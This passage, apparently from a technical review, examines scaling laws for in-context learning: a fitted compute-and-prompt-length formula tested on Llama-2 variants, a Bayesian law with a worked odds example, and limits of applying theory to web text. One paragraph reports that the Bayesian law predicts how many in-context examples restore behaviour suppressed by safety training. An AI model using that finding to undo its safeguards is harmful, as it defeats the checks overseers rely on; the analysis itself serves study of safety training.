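where C is training compute, ℓ is the prompt's length in tokens, L is the longest prompt the model can handle, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. The sigmoid σ drops to zero when the prompt is too long. (They print the difference inside it the other way round, which would penalise short prompts instead.) The factors multiply because extra examples are useful only to a model that can exploit them.

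The formula was fitted to 12 versions of Llama-2, made by extending the context limits of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. The tests covered 65,500 problems, with up to 511 worked examples in the prompt.

| Type of problem | Average error of the fit | Average error on prompts over 10,000 tokens, left out of the fit | Largest error on five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.069 |
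| Common sense | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.260 |
| Translation | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.059 |

The formula describes the effect of prompt length well, though its small errors are less impressive given how low the scores are. With the fitted constants, it predicts that the two Llama models would score only about 0.13 and 0.16 on arithmetic even with an unlimited prompt.

The evidence on pretraining is much weaker. All 12 versions used about 2 trillion tokens, and extending the context limit added less than 0.2 per cent to that total. The twofold range of compute therefore comes almost entirely from model size, so the fit can't be used to estimate the effect of more pretraining data. There were also effectively only two levels of compute, and a curve with two free constants can pass through any two points. The five other models are a better test, but they also differ in architecture and training data. Montgomery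 and colleagues acknowledge that the range of compute is narrow and that they don't account for the data mix.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start instead from the idea that a language model approximates a Bayesian learner choosing among tasks. Their law has three ingredients: a prior weight ρ_k for each task, the probability p_k that the task gives to a typical example, and an efficiency e for how much the model learns from each example. Bayes' rule then gives the next example an expected probability of

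Σ_k ρ_k p_k^(en+1) / Σ_k ρ_k p_k^(en).

Suppose a model gives a behaviour a prior weight of 1 per cent, and each example of it has a probability of 0.5 under that behaviour and 0.1 under the alternative. With e = 1, each example multiplies the odds by five, so after three examples the behaviour is the more probable explanation. If later training cuts the prior weight to 0.01 per cent, six examples are needed. In tests on instruction-tuned models, the law accurately predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

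In experiments with GPT-2 models of different sizes, the law was about as accurate as existing laws that don't assume the models are Bayesian, so its accuracy alone is not evidence that they are. The law also takes the prior weights as given, so it describes how a trained model responds to n examples, but not how many pretraining tasks produced those weights.

### Why the theorems give no numbers for web text

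Applying any of the bounds to a language model requires values for T, K and N, which web text doesn't determine. Llama-2's 2 trillion training tokens fill about 490 million windows of 4,096 tokens. If each window is a new task, then K, the number of tasks, is also about 490 million, and a term of order 1/K is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the text contains only 1,000 broad kinds of task, the same term is 0.001, nearly 500,000 times larger. Either count is defensible because the tasks in the data aren't labeled.

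Web documents aren't independent draws either. Suppose a million documents come from 1,000 websites, and differences between sites account for half of the variation between documents. Those million documents would estimate an overall average, as in the building example, only about as precisely as 2,000 independent ones. Text is also grouped in many other ways, including by author, topic, genre and copied passages, and each grouping would change the effective number of tasks.

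Most of the theorems also assume N independent examples of a single task, so setting N to a sequence length such as 4,096 tokens would have no clear meaning. A training window can contain several unrelated documents, and a single document can switch from telling a story to listing prices. Even within one task, each sentence depends on those before it.

Finally, ICL risk is an average over new tasks, but a public benchmark may include tasks, or even exact questions, that the model saw in pretraining. In the regression experiments with a fixed pool of tasks, a predictor that had memorised 32,768 tasks had an error near 0 on those tasks and about 0.9 on new ones. If half the test tasks came from the pool, its measured error would be about 0.45, which would understate its error on new tasks by half. Hollmann and colleagues cite avoiding such overlap as one reason for pretraining on synthetic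 tables.
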